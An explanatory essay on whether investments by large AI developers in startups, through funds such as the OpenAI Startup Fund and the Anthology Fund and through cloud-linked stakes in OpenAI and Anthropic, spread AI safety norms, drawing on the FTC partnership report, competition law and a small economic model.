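# Does investment by large AI developers in startups affect how safety norms spread?

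## Which deals are at issue, and what is a safety norm?

Corporate venture capital is investment in startups by an operating company, or by a fund tied to it, for strategic as well as financial gain. A carmaker that buys shares in a battery startup wants an early look at the batteries as well as a rise in the share price. The large artificial intelligence (AI) developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta), which train the leading models, have become investors of this sort. They back younger companies with cash, free computing and long cloud contracts, and some of these developers own shares in one another.

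The same companies have written many of the safety rules that exist for AI products. They publish lists of forbidden uses, test new models for dangerous abilities before release and, to differing degrees, report incidents. A startup that takes their money might adopt some of these practices, or it might not change. If it tests other companies' AI, it might also lose some of the independence that made its tests useful. Investors rarely publish their contracts, so most of the evidence on these possibilities is indirect.

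"Startup" here covers both a three-person company with a first cheque for $100,000 and companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two take in billions from larger companies, while funds bearing their names invest in smaller ones. A practice could in principle spread down such a chain, from a cloud company to a model developer to an app maker.

### Five kinds of deal

The simplest deal is direct equity, a purchase of shares. In *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, including $30 billion from SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. SoftBank is not a large AI developer, so its stake is a useful baseline, an exchange of money for part of the company. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new investment, so $30 billion buys a little under 4 per cent.

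The investor is often also a supplier. In a deal that pairs equity with a cloud commitment, the startup sells shares and promises to spend a set sum on the investor's cloud services. Microsoft agreed to such a deal with Anthropic in November 2025, when it pledged to invest up to $5 billion and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Amazon's part in the 2026 OpenAI round is broadly similar, since OpenAI announced a strategic partnership with Amazon alongside Amazon's $50 billion investment. In these deals the investor is both a part-owner of the startup and its cloud provider, and either relationship could include rules about safety.

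A developer can also lend its name and help to a separate fund that buys shares in small startups. The OpenAI Startup Fund is the best-documented case. Such a fund reaches far more startups than the giant funding rounds do, but invests much less in each.

Credits are free or discounted use of a company's cloud or AI models, given instead of cash or alongside it. The credits themselves give the company no shares or vote in the startup. Microsoft for Startups, the Google for Startups Cloud Program and Amazon's AWS Activate are standing programmes that offer them. A credit costs the company less than its face value because the company supplies its own product, and it gets the startup's engineers using that product early.

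In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a startup's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company. In March 2024, for example, Microsoft licensed the models of Inflection AI, a chatbot developer, and hired two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, along with most of the staff. If safety practices depend on employees' habits, a deal like this brings those practices into the large company. The startup keeps its written policies but loses many of the people who applied them.

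Executives' personal investments fall just outside these categories. Fortune (2023) reported that the University of Michigan's endowment was the only outside investor in Hydrazine IV, a fund belonging to the private venture firm of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Hydrazine is separate from the OpenAI Startup Fund, though Altman has been connected to both.

### The OpenAI Startup Fund

OpenAI launched its Startup Fund in May 2021. It planned to raise $100 million and eventually raised just over $175 million, according to Coinspeaker's *OpenAI Closes $175 Million Startup Investment Fund*. OpenAI contributed none of the money. Microsoft and other OpenAI partners supplied it as limited partners, investors who leave the choice of startups to a manager.

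Altman managed OpenAI's Startup Fund at first. He raised the money, made the investment decisions and legally owned the fund, which was unusual for what looked from outside like a corporate venture arm. Reuters' *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* (2024) described a securities filing of 29 March 2024 that ended this arrangement. Control passed to Ian Hathaway, who had helped manage the fund since 2021. OpenAI had maintained that Altman had no financial interest in the fund, and it told the news site Axios that his control was a temporary way to get started quickly, as The Decoder reported.

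The OpenAI Startup Fund's investments include Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, the coding tool Cursor, the language-teaching app Speak and Ambience Healthcare. VCPost's *OpenAI Startup Fund Secures Additional $5 Million in Latest Funding Round* cited a count of at least 16 companies in 2024. F4 Fund's investor directory lists the OpenAI fund's usual cheque as $1 million to $5 million and notes that the fund does not focus on companies that only build models or infrastructure. Most of these startups build products on models trained by others, so testing whether a new model could help to make a weapon is largely the model developer's responsibility, and the norms that could spread to the startups are mainly rules on use, testing the finished product and reporting failures.

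The main fund was followed by a series of single-purpose vehicles, legal entities that usually pool money for one investment. The first, OpenAI Startup Fund SPV I, filed its *Form D* (2024) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 February 2024, claiming an exemption that limits sales to very wealthy individuals and institutions. VCPost put the first three vehicles at $10 million, $15 million and $5 million. Ithildin's *OpenAI Startup Fund SPVs*, an anonymous tally of the filings, lists six vehicles up to August 2025 and a total of about $304 million raised, including the main fund. It gives $25 million for the second vehicle, where VCPost gives $15 million, so the total could be off by about $10 million. The $325 million that The Decoder and others quoted in 2024 is the fund's gross assets rather than money raised, and presumably reflects a rise in the value of its holdings.

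OpenAI could benefit from a fund in which it had no money. The Information reported that the company used perks and early access to win places in deals, and that the strategy could tie a generation of young companies to OpenAI's models and Microsoft's cloud. OpenAI had also started an accelerator called Converge, which invested in ten companies within about a month. A startup can become tied to OpenAI's models even if no contract requires it to use them. If it gets a new model before its competitors, it has good reason to build on it, and rebuilding the product on another company's model later takes time and money.

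OpenAI's representatives told venture investors that the company would soon start raising a second fund, far larger than the first, and wanted an established investor to lead more of its deals, The Information reported. By September 2026 OpenAI had launched a $400 million second fund and paid for all of it from its own balance sheet, according to The CODEW's *Startup Funding Watch* (2026), a trade newsletter. If that is right, OpenAI now owns the fund rather than just sponsoring it. Gains on the first fund's shares in startups belonged to Microsoft and the other outside investors, and any rights attached to the shares belonged to the fund, whereas in the second fund both would ultimately belong to OpenAI. A developer with this kind of ownership would be in a much stronger position to ask its startups for safety practices, and would have a direct financial stake in how fast they grow.

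### The Anthology Fund and the terms of its credits

The Anthology Fund, Anthropic's mid-2024 counterpart to the OpenAI Startup Fund, has a different structure. The venture firm Menlo Ventures finances the $100 million programme, according to Anthropic's announcement. Menlo's partners select the startups and invest at least $100,000 in each. Anthropic contributes $25,000 in credits per startup, access to its products and research, and staff time. These terms imply, though neither company says so explicitly, that Menlo's side holds the shares and that Anthropic gains no shareholder vote through the fund.

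Menlo Ventures also holds shares in Anthropic. Its *Powering AI Innovation* reports that the firm first invested in early 2023 and led a large follow-on round in 2024. When a startup in the fund chooses Claude, Anthropic's model, it therefore adds to the revenue of a company Menlo partly owns. The owner of a platform profits when more products depend on it, whoever pays for those products. VCPost's *Anthropic, Menlo Launches $100M Fund To Invest in AI Startups* compared the programme to the iFund, which Apple and the venture firm Kleiner Perkins set up in 2008 to back developers of software for Apple's mobile devices.

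Menlo tells applicants that they need not build on Claude, but it expects "the best developers will want to use the best model", meaning Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then new. VCPost relayed a report, citing the Menlo partner Tim Tully, that using Anthropic's models could improve a startup's chances of selection. The $25,000 can be spent only on Anthropic's models. It adds a quarter to the minimum investment, enough to settle the choice of model for a prototype, but it is a small discount for a company raising several million dollars.

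The public terms include very few safety requirements. Menlo Ventures describes an application, a meeting, due diligence and a final decision. It lists the benefits as credits, quarterly sessions with Menlo and Anthropic leaders, two demo days a year and shared office space. It does not mention requiring a startup to test its product for harm, publish a policy or report incidents. Private contracts could still require these things, since Menlo negotiates the details of each investment. A startup that spends the credits also becomes an Anthropic customer and accepts the same rules as any other customer.

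The fund's five areas of interest include "trust and safety tooling", along with AI infrastructure, novel applications in fields such as health and law, consumer products, and applications with broad social benefit. Menlo is therefore offering to invest in companies that sell safety products, which may well increase the supply of those products. But the offer doesn't require anything of the other companies in the portfolio, such as those making a consumer app or a legal assistant, and they may do no more about safety than they would have done anyway.

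### What a safety norm is

A safety norm is a shared expectation about how to limit harm from AI. Examples include testing a product before release, reporting incidents, and keeping a usage policy, which is a model provider's rules on what its models may be used for. A norm differs from a contract term because it is shared. A startup that tests its product only because an investor's contract requires it may stop when the investor sells its stake. Testing has become a norm when the startup's engineers, customers and competitors also expect it and would object if it stopped.

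Norms spread in stages, and people can easily mistake an early stage for a late one. An imaginary startup, for example, makes software that drafts doctors' notes from recorded consultations. Its investor suggests a rule that no new version goes to clinics until staff have tested it on several hundred past consultations and checked the notes for invented symptoms or drugs. The startup is still at an early stage when it publishes the rule on its website, which takes only an afternoon's work.

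Following the rule means collecting the consultations, running the check before each release and holding back the versions that fail. Outsiders can seldom see this happen, so the evidence would be test records, a named person with the authority to stop a release, or similar results from an independent evaluator (an organisation that tests AI systems and is not owned or controlled by their developer).

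Then a hospital chain offers the startup its largest contract yet, on condition that the new version arrives within a week, but the check takes two weeks. If the startup completes the check and risks losing the contract, it has kept the rule when doing so was costly. This stage matters most for safety because the pressure to release early is strongest when a product is new and in demand. It is also the hardest stage to observe, because companies do not usually announce contracts they lost through caution, and outsiders learn that a company skipped a check mainly when something goes wrong.

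The stages do not always come in order. A team of four may check every release carefully but never write a policy because nobody has asked for one. Counting policies on websites would miss that team and include a competitor that had only copied a template.

Sociologists call what the competitor did decoupling, which means adopting a policy on paper without changing practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan set out the idea in a 1977 article on why organisations have so many formal procedures with so little effect on daily work. They argued that organisations need to look proper to the outsiders they depend on, but the procedures that look proper often get in the way of the work. So organisations adopt the procedures and avoid checking closely whether anyone follows them. A young AI company fits this description well, because its investors and large customers like to see a safety policy, its staff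 have little time, and few outsiders will ever check whether they follow it.

Decoupling can happen in good faith. A founder may agree to a policy during a funding round, fully intending to hire someone to run it, and then spend the money on engineers. An organisation can also do what its policy says without getting the intended result. In a 2012 review of this research, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell called this a gap between means and ends, and distinguished it from a gap between policy and practice. The doctors'-notes startup would have a gap between means and ends if it ran its check faithfully on consultations in English but sold the product to clinics where half the patients speak Spanish.

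Even when a startup has clearly adopted a safety norm, its investor may not be the reason. For example, a startup that Menlo funds through the Anthology Fund as trust and safety tooling will probably already have a careful founder, a written policy and customers who ask hard questions. This is a selection effect, a difference between funded and unfunded startups that existed before the investment. To show that the investor changed the startup's practices, one would need to know what the startup did before and after the deal, and what a similar startup without the investment did over the same period.

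## What do the contracts and competition rules let an investor influence?

An investor that wants a startup to test its products more carefully might persuade or compel it through a board seat, a right to see test results, or a clause in the cloud contract. Companies keep most of these terms private, but in January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over the agreements behind their partnerships. FTC staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

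The FTC staff report covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Staff picked these because press coverage suggested they were the largest. The findings therefore apply to investors with billions at stake, and may have little bearing on a small startup that receives $100,000 and some credits.

### How the FTC gathered its evidence

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency demand documents and written answers from a company without suspecting it of breaking the law. The five companies sent material until September 2024, and FTC staff added public information up to January 2025. The staff had the companies' responses to a demand for every agreement and side letter, along with internal strategy papers and notes from a board meeting.

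Readers of the report see much less, because staff removed names, merged findings and blacked out passages to protect trade secrets. A typical finding is that "at least one" partnership includes a certain right. Readers usually can't tell whether that right belongs to Microsoft, Amazon or Google, or which rights occur together in the same deal. Some of the redactions cover what an investor can influence. For example, staff wrote that one partnership gave the cloud company input on something, but blacked out what it was.

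### The money and the cloud commitments

The FTC took its investment figures from press reports and company announcements rather than from the confidential papers. By January 2025, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Anthropic had received $8 billion from Amazon and $2.55 billion from Google. OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to spend much of this money on their investors' cloud services, though OpenAI's commitment was reported only as "billions".

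FTC staff called this arrangement circular spending because part of the investment comes back to the investor as cloud revenue. The arrangement also limits the investor's risk. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, the company could use the computers itself or rent them to someone else.

These sums are far out of date for Anthropic, which went public in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, took the newer figures from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company gives to buyers of its shares.

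| Investor in Anthropic | Invested by January 2025 | Invested by November 2026 | Cloud commitment known in January 2025 | Cloud commitment in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $8 billion | about $18 billion | at least $4 billion | at least $110 billion, to April 2036 |
| Google | $2.55 billion | about $33 billion | at least $3 billion | at least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 |

Amazon can invest another $15 billion in Anthropic under an existing agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). In April 2026, Google promised Anthropic up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid at once and the rest dependent on milestones, according to Nolan's *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (2026). Amazon also became OpenAI's second large cloud backer, investing several times as much in OpenAI's 2026 round as Microsoft had put in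 by the time of the FTC report.

Anthropic's cloud commitments have grown much faster than the investments. It now owes Amazon about six times what Amazon has invested, and Google nearly four times what Google has invested. It must pay "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus. Spread evenly, the two commitments come to about $27.5 billion a year, compared with revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The real payments will be uneven, and revenue is growing quickly. Still, a cloud commitment can make caution expensive, even if nobody was thinking about safety when they signed it. If Anthropic held back a new model for three months of extra safety tests, it would have to keep paying for the computers while it waited for the model's revenue.

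Anthropic published the contracts alongside its stock market filing, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. The targets are blacked out. So a large investor already releases money to an AI developer in stages, on proof of results. The same kind of clause could make a payment depend on an independent evaluator having tested the latest model, though the conditions that Rijo describes concern revenue and the supply of computing.

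### What each right could carry or block

The FTC report describes the investors' rights in some detail, but it treats them as competition issues. The claims about safety below are therefore mostly inferences from how each right works.

The mildest right, found in at least one partnership, lets the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the developer. An executive might ask whether outsiders had tested a new model's ability to help with cyberattacks, or why the model was late. The developer would have to listen but could then decide for itself. FTC staff noted that companies had used these rights to varying degrees, and that the rights differed in how much they could affect a developer's daily work.

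At least one cloud company was also entitled to advance notice of important decisions. For safety, notice is more useful a month before a release, when an investor still has time to read the test results and object, than the day before, when it can do little except prepare its own announcement. An investor that has planned a product launch around the release date also has its own reason to oppose any delay.

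A board seat gives an investor more influence, because directors help decide strategy and budgets. They can ask for a safety report at every meeting and vote against a plan that lacks one. The FTC noted that one person had sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years. That person was LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in 2023. A shared director can bring habits from each company to the other, but owes a duty to both and may have to leave discussions where their interests conflict.

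Microsoft later had an observer on OpenAI's board. An observer normally attends meetings and reads the board papers but has no vote. An observer can therefore learn that a company has skipped a test and complain, but cannot stop the release.

Exclusivity gives an investor a different kind of power. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the companies reaffirmed this in 2023. If a developer can run its models on only one cloud, the cloud's owner can back its rules with a threat to stop the service. Moving to another cloud is slow even when the contract allows it. Changes in OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after the partnership began. Exclusivity could also hinder safety work. Depending on the contract's wording, a developer might need its investor's permission to lend a model to an independent evaluator on another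 company's cloud.

Anthropic is less dependent on any one provider. An announcement of its May 2026 funding round, published by the Singaporean state investment fund GIC (2026), described Claude as the first leading model available on all three of the largest clouds. But Amazon remained Anthropic's main provider, and The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic* reported that the 2026 deal commits Anthropic to several generations of Amazon's own chips, which other clouds do not offer. Anthropic may therefore find it hard to move its computing to another provider, even though it sells Claude on all three clouds.

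Parity terms require the developer to treat the investor's cloud as well as it treats its own service. One cloud company told the FTC that it had sought parity in release dates, features, prices, marketing and terms of service. Terms of service are the closest the FTC staff report comes to usage policies, which those terms usually require customers to follow. Parity in these terms might mean that customers who use the model through the investor's cloud accept the same rules as those who go directly to the developer. The cloud company said only that it had sought parity, and FTC staff did not discuss what parity would mean for misuse.

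Parity can also interfere with a cautious release. Suppose a developer wants to offer a new model to a few hundred of its own customers, watch for misuse for a month and then open it to everyone. In at least one of the partnerships, the developer could not release a model on its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud. The developer would have to include the investor's cloud customers in the trial or postpone it until the investor was ready. A small private test might not count as a release, depending on the contract's wording.

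Information rights could help spread a safety norm with little effort. An investor that receives a monthly list of incidents can see whether the startup tracks them and can ask questions when the same failure recurs. FTC staff described investors receiving business information instead. At least one cloud company could see how many customers its partner had, and one received weekly revenue trends. At least one contract explicitly required the developer to share financial and performance data. None of the legible examples mentions incidents, misuse or failed safety tests. Since people tend to manage what they see regularly, investors who receive this kind of information will probably focus more on sales than on safety.

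Knowledge also moved from the developers to the investors. FTC staff found that the deals could give cloud companies direct access to model specifications and to the developers' methods for testing and deploying models. A footnote cites OpenAI's Model Spec as an example of a specification. It describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, including what they should refuse to do. One cloud company wrote that a partnership would help it learn the "art" of refining such models. Developers refine models partly to make them more useful, but also to train them to refuse dangerous requests. So a safety practice could spread from the startup to its investor, the opposite of the direction people usually have in mind.

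Exchanging staff may be the most promising way to change daily practice. At least one partnership allowed employees of one company to join teams at the other and spend most of their time there. One company called these employees the "primary vehicle" for passing on knowledge about technology. An engineer who has spent years checking every release for leaks of private data will probably keep doing so in a new team, and colleagues may copy the habit. But one company wanted its senior engineers to make models faster, improve fine-tuning and support training. Fine-tuning is additional training that adjusts a model's behaviour, so it may include safety work. The FTC report does not record anyone being sent to a partner to work on safety.

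### What the FTC asked about safety

An appendix to the FTC report reproduces the five demands that the agency sent to each company. None mentions safety, testing for dangerous abilities, usage policies or incident reports. The first is for all agreements and the reasons for the deal. The second concerns how much influence each company has over its partner, including over product launches and withdrawals, staffing and access. The third covers internal studies of the deal's effects, and the fourth covers exclusivity, privileged access and any limits on the partner's freedom to set its own terms. The fifth is for whatever the companies had already given to other governments.

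Even so, these demands should have captured most written safety terms. A clause requiring a developer to test its models would appear in the agreements. If an investor imposed a rule on the developer's customers, that rule would count as a limit on the developer's freedom to set terms. If such terms existed, FTC staff probably received them but had no particular reason to discuss them in a report on competition.

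The legible parts of the report refer directly to safety as part of a partnership only once. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat, a company spokesperson promised regular meetings that would "ensure stronger collaboration across safety and security". The FTC took this statement from a newspaper. Elsewhere, FTC staff mention training models to reduce harm and a content filter that Microsoft advertises with its cloud service, but they do not connect either to an investor's rights.

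The contracts may have contained safety terms that do not appear in the legible text of the FTC's report. For instance, Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint board for reviewing the safety of releases, which that text does not mention. The lack of safety material in the report reflects the questions FTC staff were asking. In a blog post about the report, they proposed six subjects for future study, including cloud fees, data advantages and the steering of customers towards a cloud company's own models, but not safety.

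The FTC's five commissioners voted unanimously to let staff publish the report, but two of them disagreed with parts of it. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) valued the account of the deals but objected to the section on their possible consequences. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support general conclusions about the industry, and he advised readers to skip that section or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". His objection applies at least as strongly to any conclusion about safety, which the study was not designed to examine.

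The second dissenting commissioner, Holyoak (2025), suggested in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* that the agency might later ask whether contracts between these companies pass on terms or design requirements that restrict free speech in consumer products. She pointed out that several of the companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop AI. A usage policy would spread in the same way, with a large company accepting a rule and writing it into contracts that shape other companies' products. She thought this process might be a form of censorship. If an investor required its startups to block certain requests, the requirement's effect on their products could therefore attract a regulator's attention.

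### Do merger rules discourage investors from asking?

Competition law might, as a side effect, keep safety norms from spreading. Regulators review a deal when it gives one company enough influence over another. Investors dislike these reviews, which are slow and can end in a ban, so they may refuse votes and board seats that they could have used to insist on better safety practices.

The law gives investors a reason to think this way. In the United States, companies must notify the government before certain large purchases of voting shares. A purchase of non-voting shares doesn't require this notice, although the government can still challenge it if it harms competition. UK law addresses influence more directly. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can examine a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, a lower standard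 than control. Votes matter to that test, and board seats and commercial ties can too.

Microsoft's behaviour in 2024 fits the argument well. The CMA had asked for comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023, and the European Commission and the FTC began looking into it the following month. In July 2024, Microsoft gave up its observer seat, one of its few formal positions inside OpenAI. It did so to stave off antitrust scrutiny, according to the Reuters headline that the FTC cites.

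It is much less clear that Microsoft lost any influence over safety. It would still receive information from OpenAI, and the promised meetings were partly about safety. A board observer could not have voted against a release anyway. Microsoft mainly gave up the right to attend board meetings and hear the directors argue. This could matter in a crisis, when a written summary arrives too late, but in ordinary times a meeting between the two companies' safety staff might achieve more.

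Amazon owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 per cent, as Lichtenberg reported. None of those shares carries a vote, so the two companies cannot elect any directors, despite having invested about $51 billion between them. According to earlier court disclosures cited by the fund-services company Allocations, Google also had no board seat or board observer.

But Anthropic had its own reasons to keep votes from Amazon and Google. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an unusual structure that the company links to its commitment to AI safety. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects a majority of the board. A company organised by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. The non-voting shares belong mainly to what the filing calls strategic business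 partners. They generally become voting shares if a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so the restriction applies to the partner rather than to the shares. One would expect this if Anthropic wanted to stop its suppliers and competitors from steering it, or if Amazon and Google wanted to avoid merger reviews, and both may be true.

If Anthropic did want the restriction, that changes what the missing votes mean for safety. The argument assumes that an investor would use its votes to make a startup more careful. A founder who worries about commercial pressure expects investors to make the startup less careful, and treats non-voting shares as a way to protect its safety practices. Without votes, Amazon and Google can't vote to strengthen Anthropic's safety practices or to weaken them.

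There is better evidence that investors limit their own stakes. Amazon also holds notes that it can convert into Anthropic shares. Lichtenberg reported that these can convert only while Amazon's stake is at or below 12 per cent, and that Amazon chose not to waive this limit for the stock market listing. Full conversion would have raised its stake to 23.6 per cent. Amazon passed up a larger stake that it apparently could have had, but its reasons are not public and could concern accounting or tax as well as merger law. The new shares would in any case have given it no votes. Nolan reported a contractual limit of 15 per cent on Google's holding.

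The argument fits less well with what the investors kept. An investor determined to avoid any appearance of influence would also avoid exclusivity, parity terms and access to its partner's finances. The FTC found all of these in the partnerships, so the companies seem to have kept the rights that make money while giving up the ones regulators notice first. Cloud companies also have power as distributors. According to Lichtenberg, about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from sales through their marketplaces, where customers buy Claude on their existing cloud accounts. Even if Amazon owned no shares in Anthropic, it could require every model on its marketplace to pass a safety test, and Anthropic would find it very hard to refuse.

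Regulators have also investigated deals that were not formally acquisitions. The CMA opened a merger inquiry into Microsoft's licence-and-hire deal with Inflection, although Microsoft did not buy the company. It then investigated Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and by January 2025 it had closed all three cases, as the FTC noted. An investor could conclude that non-voting shares and licences offer little protection from an inquiry, but also that inquiries tend to end without much harm. The outcomes do not show whether the law had changed the deals, because companies that had carefully limited their influence would also expect their cases to close.

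Merger law probably discourages a safety condition more when the condition gives the investor more control over the startup. A right to receive a summary of safety tests gives the investor very little control. A duty to have an outside evaluator test each model is a little more intrusive, but the startup still decides what to build, when to sell it and at what price. A right to veto any release the investor thinks unsafe is much more intrusive. An investor that sells competing models could use it to delay a competitor, and a regulator would have good reason to treat it as influence over the startup's commercial policy. Merger law may therefore discourage the strongest safety rights, particularly for investors that are also competitors. The weaker terms are inexpensive and carry little legal risk, so if investors do not ask for them, fear of merger rules is unlikely to be the main reason.

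### Could several investors agree on common safety conditions?

A startup can ignore one investor's safety conditions if another will fund it without them. Investors could prevent this by all setting the same conditions. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia all own part of Anthropic, so they could in principle write one set of conditions together. They could put these in the existing investors' rights agreement, one of the contracts Rijo lists, since shareholders commonly use such agreements to set out shared terms.

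Competition law is an obstacle because several of these investors compete with one another and with the startup. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements almost automatically, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. Safety fits awkwardly into that test because a safety measure can benefit the public without benefiting competition.

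In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the US Supreme Court considered an ethics code that forbade engineers to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider this as a defence, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that judges could not make an exception whenever competition seemed unsafe. For the same reason, a group of AI investors that agreed to hold back a competitor's product could not justify the delay simply by showing that the product was dangerous.

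Shared safety standards are easier to defend under antitrust law. In Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic tubing out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court held that the association's role in setting standards did not make the manufacturers immune from antitrust law. It also recognised that private safety standards can help competition when experts set them on their merits and the procedure keeps members with something to gain from biasing the result. For example, buyers can compare products more easily when they know all of them have passed the same test.

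Neither case involved AI or investors, so applying them here is partly guesswork. A promise by one startup to its own shareholders that it will test each model against a published standard looks fairly safe. The investors are already putting money into the same company and need to agree on terms, and the startup remains free to set its prices and release dates. The risk would be much greater if Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to deny computing to every startup that refused their conditions. FTC staff reported that AI computing has few providers and high demand. A startup shut out by all three might be unable to train a large model, and it could argue that its competitors had organised a boycott.

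The choice of safety test can also favor large companies. A rule that a developer must spend $20 million on safety checks before each release would be easy for Google to meet but ruinous for a company of 30 people. Investors could reduce this problem by letting an independent body set and publish the standard, and by basing the required tests on what a model can do. If each investor then decided for itself whether to require the standard, there might be no agreement between competitors for a court to examine.

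Even a well-designed condition would risk giving competitors sensitive information. Detailed test results can reveal what an unreleased model does well and when it will be ready, and several of the investors receiving them would be selling their own models. Lichtenberg quoted a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that its cloud arrangements already give these companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms". The startup could instead send the full results to an independent evaluator, which would tell the investors only whether the model had passed.

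## Why might an investor raise or lower a startup's safety effort?

Competition law leaves an investor fairly free to ask for a summary of a startup's safety tests. Whether it wants to depends on what it gains if the startup is careful and what it loses if the startup is slow. A large AI developer has a lot at stake in both, because a careless startup could damage its well-known name, and a slow one could buy less of the computing or models that the developer often sells it.

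Suppose a large AI developer owns a tenth of the imaginary startup that drafts doctors' notes. The developer also supplies the model behind the startup's product.

### Reasons to raise it

The developer could make part of its investment conditional on safety work. For example, it might pay half at signing and the rest once the startup has run its safety check on several hundred past consultations. This can lead a founder to do testing they would otherwise have skipped. But the startup only has to meet the condition as written, so a founder in a hurry may produce a test report without making the product safer.

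Safety advice costs a developer less than other kinds of support, and may achieve more when the startup's founder is willing but inexperienced. For example, a team of six building a medical transcription tool may never have tested a language model, and may not think to test it on noisy recordings or patients with strong accents. The developer could also lend the startup an engineer for a few months. The startup may also copy the developer without being asked, for example by borrowing the headings of the developer's usage policy.

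An investor can also encourage safety to protect its own reputation and money. If a startup's software designs a drug that harms a patient, newspapers will probably mention the famous investor. Bessen, Impink and Seamans (2022), in *Ethical AI Development*, suggested that investors might worry about bad publicity, about liability once courts begin to rule on AI products, and about finding a buyer for a startup with ethical problems. Shareholders can rarely lose more than they invested, so a company the size of Google probably worries more about publicity than liability.

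The investors who back venture funds may also care about AI's harms. Fehlinger (2025), in *Investors Backing Venture Capital Are Concerned by the Social Impact of AI*, announced a survey in which 75 per cent of such backers called the harms of data and AI a significant long-term investment risk. However, the survey came from an advocacy body, and respondents didn't have to act on their answers. Chen and Mezzanotti (2026), in *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy*, found that public benefit corporations, whose legal form lets them pursue social goals alongside profit, raise venture capital at twice the rate of ordinary companies. Investment in them rose when venture firms raised funds with social aims, and fell after US states adopted policies against that kind of investing. Some investors evidently do put money behind their social preferences, but this evidence is about which companies they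 choose, not how they treat those companies afterwards.

An investor's money might raise a startup's safety effort even if the investor has no interest in safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, found that workplace injuries rise when a company has more debt or suddenly loses cash, and fall when it receives unexpected cash. A startup with two months of money left will be more tempted to skip a two-week safety check than one with enough for two years.

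### Reasons to lower it

Venture investors expect a few very large successes to pay for many failures. If a scandal destroys the doctors'-notes startup, the developer loses its stake and some reputation, but if a competitor reaches the hospitals first, the developer may miss a gain of fifty times its stake. An investor who thinks this way will prefer a risky early launch to a safe late one, even though the patients would prefer the safe one.

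A developer that also sells computing has a further reason to want the startup to launch quickly, since it earns more when more people use the product. It loses revenue each week the launch is delayed and each time the startup turns away a customer as too risky. Testing also uses computing, but usually far less than a product in daily use. The developer may also want a working example to show when it launches its next model, which gives the startup a deadline unrelated to whether its product is ready.

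Dependence on the developer can also discourage a startup from disclosing safety problems. If its engineers discover that the developer's model sometimes repeats one patient's details in another's notes, they could warn other users. But the founder may keep quiet even without being threatened, because the developer supplies the model, the discounts and perhaps the next investment. Most of the resulting harm falls on other companies using the same model.

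### A small model

A little algebra helps to separate the strength of an investor's influence from its direction. Let *s* stand for the startup's safety effort, in arbitrary units. The startup gains 4*s* from it, through trusting customers and avoided failures, and pays *s*² in staff time and delay. The cost climbs faster than the gain because a sensible team does the cheap checks first. The startup therefore chooses *s* to maximise

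4*s* − *s*²

At safety effort *s*, a little more effort brings in 4 per unit and costs 2*s* per unit. The startup stops at *s* = 2, where the two are equal.

Now add an investor. Each unit of safety effort brings the investor a reputation gain *r* and costs it *g* in lost sales. *L* measures influence, from 0 if the startup ignores the investor to 1 if it counts the investor's gains and losses as fully as its own. The startup now maximises

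4*s* − *s*² + *L*(*r* − *g*)*s*

and its best choice is

*s* = 2 + *L*(*r* − *g*)/2

| Influence *L* | Reputation gain *r* | Lost sales *g* | Safety effort *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | any | 2 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Influence only magnifies the investor's existing interest. If *r* is below *g*, giving the investor a board seat makes the startup less safe, and a larger stake reduces safety further. A founder who keeps votes away from investors is in effect betting that *g* is larger than *r*.

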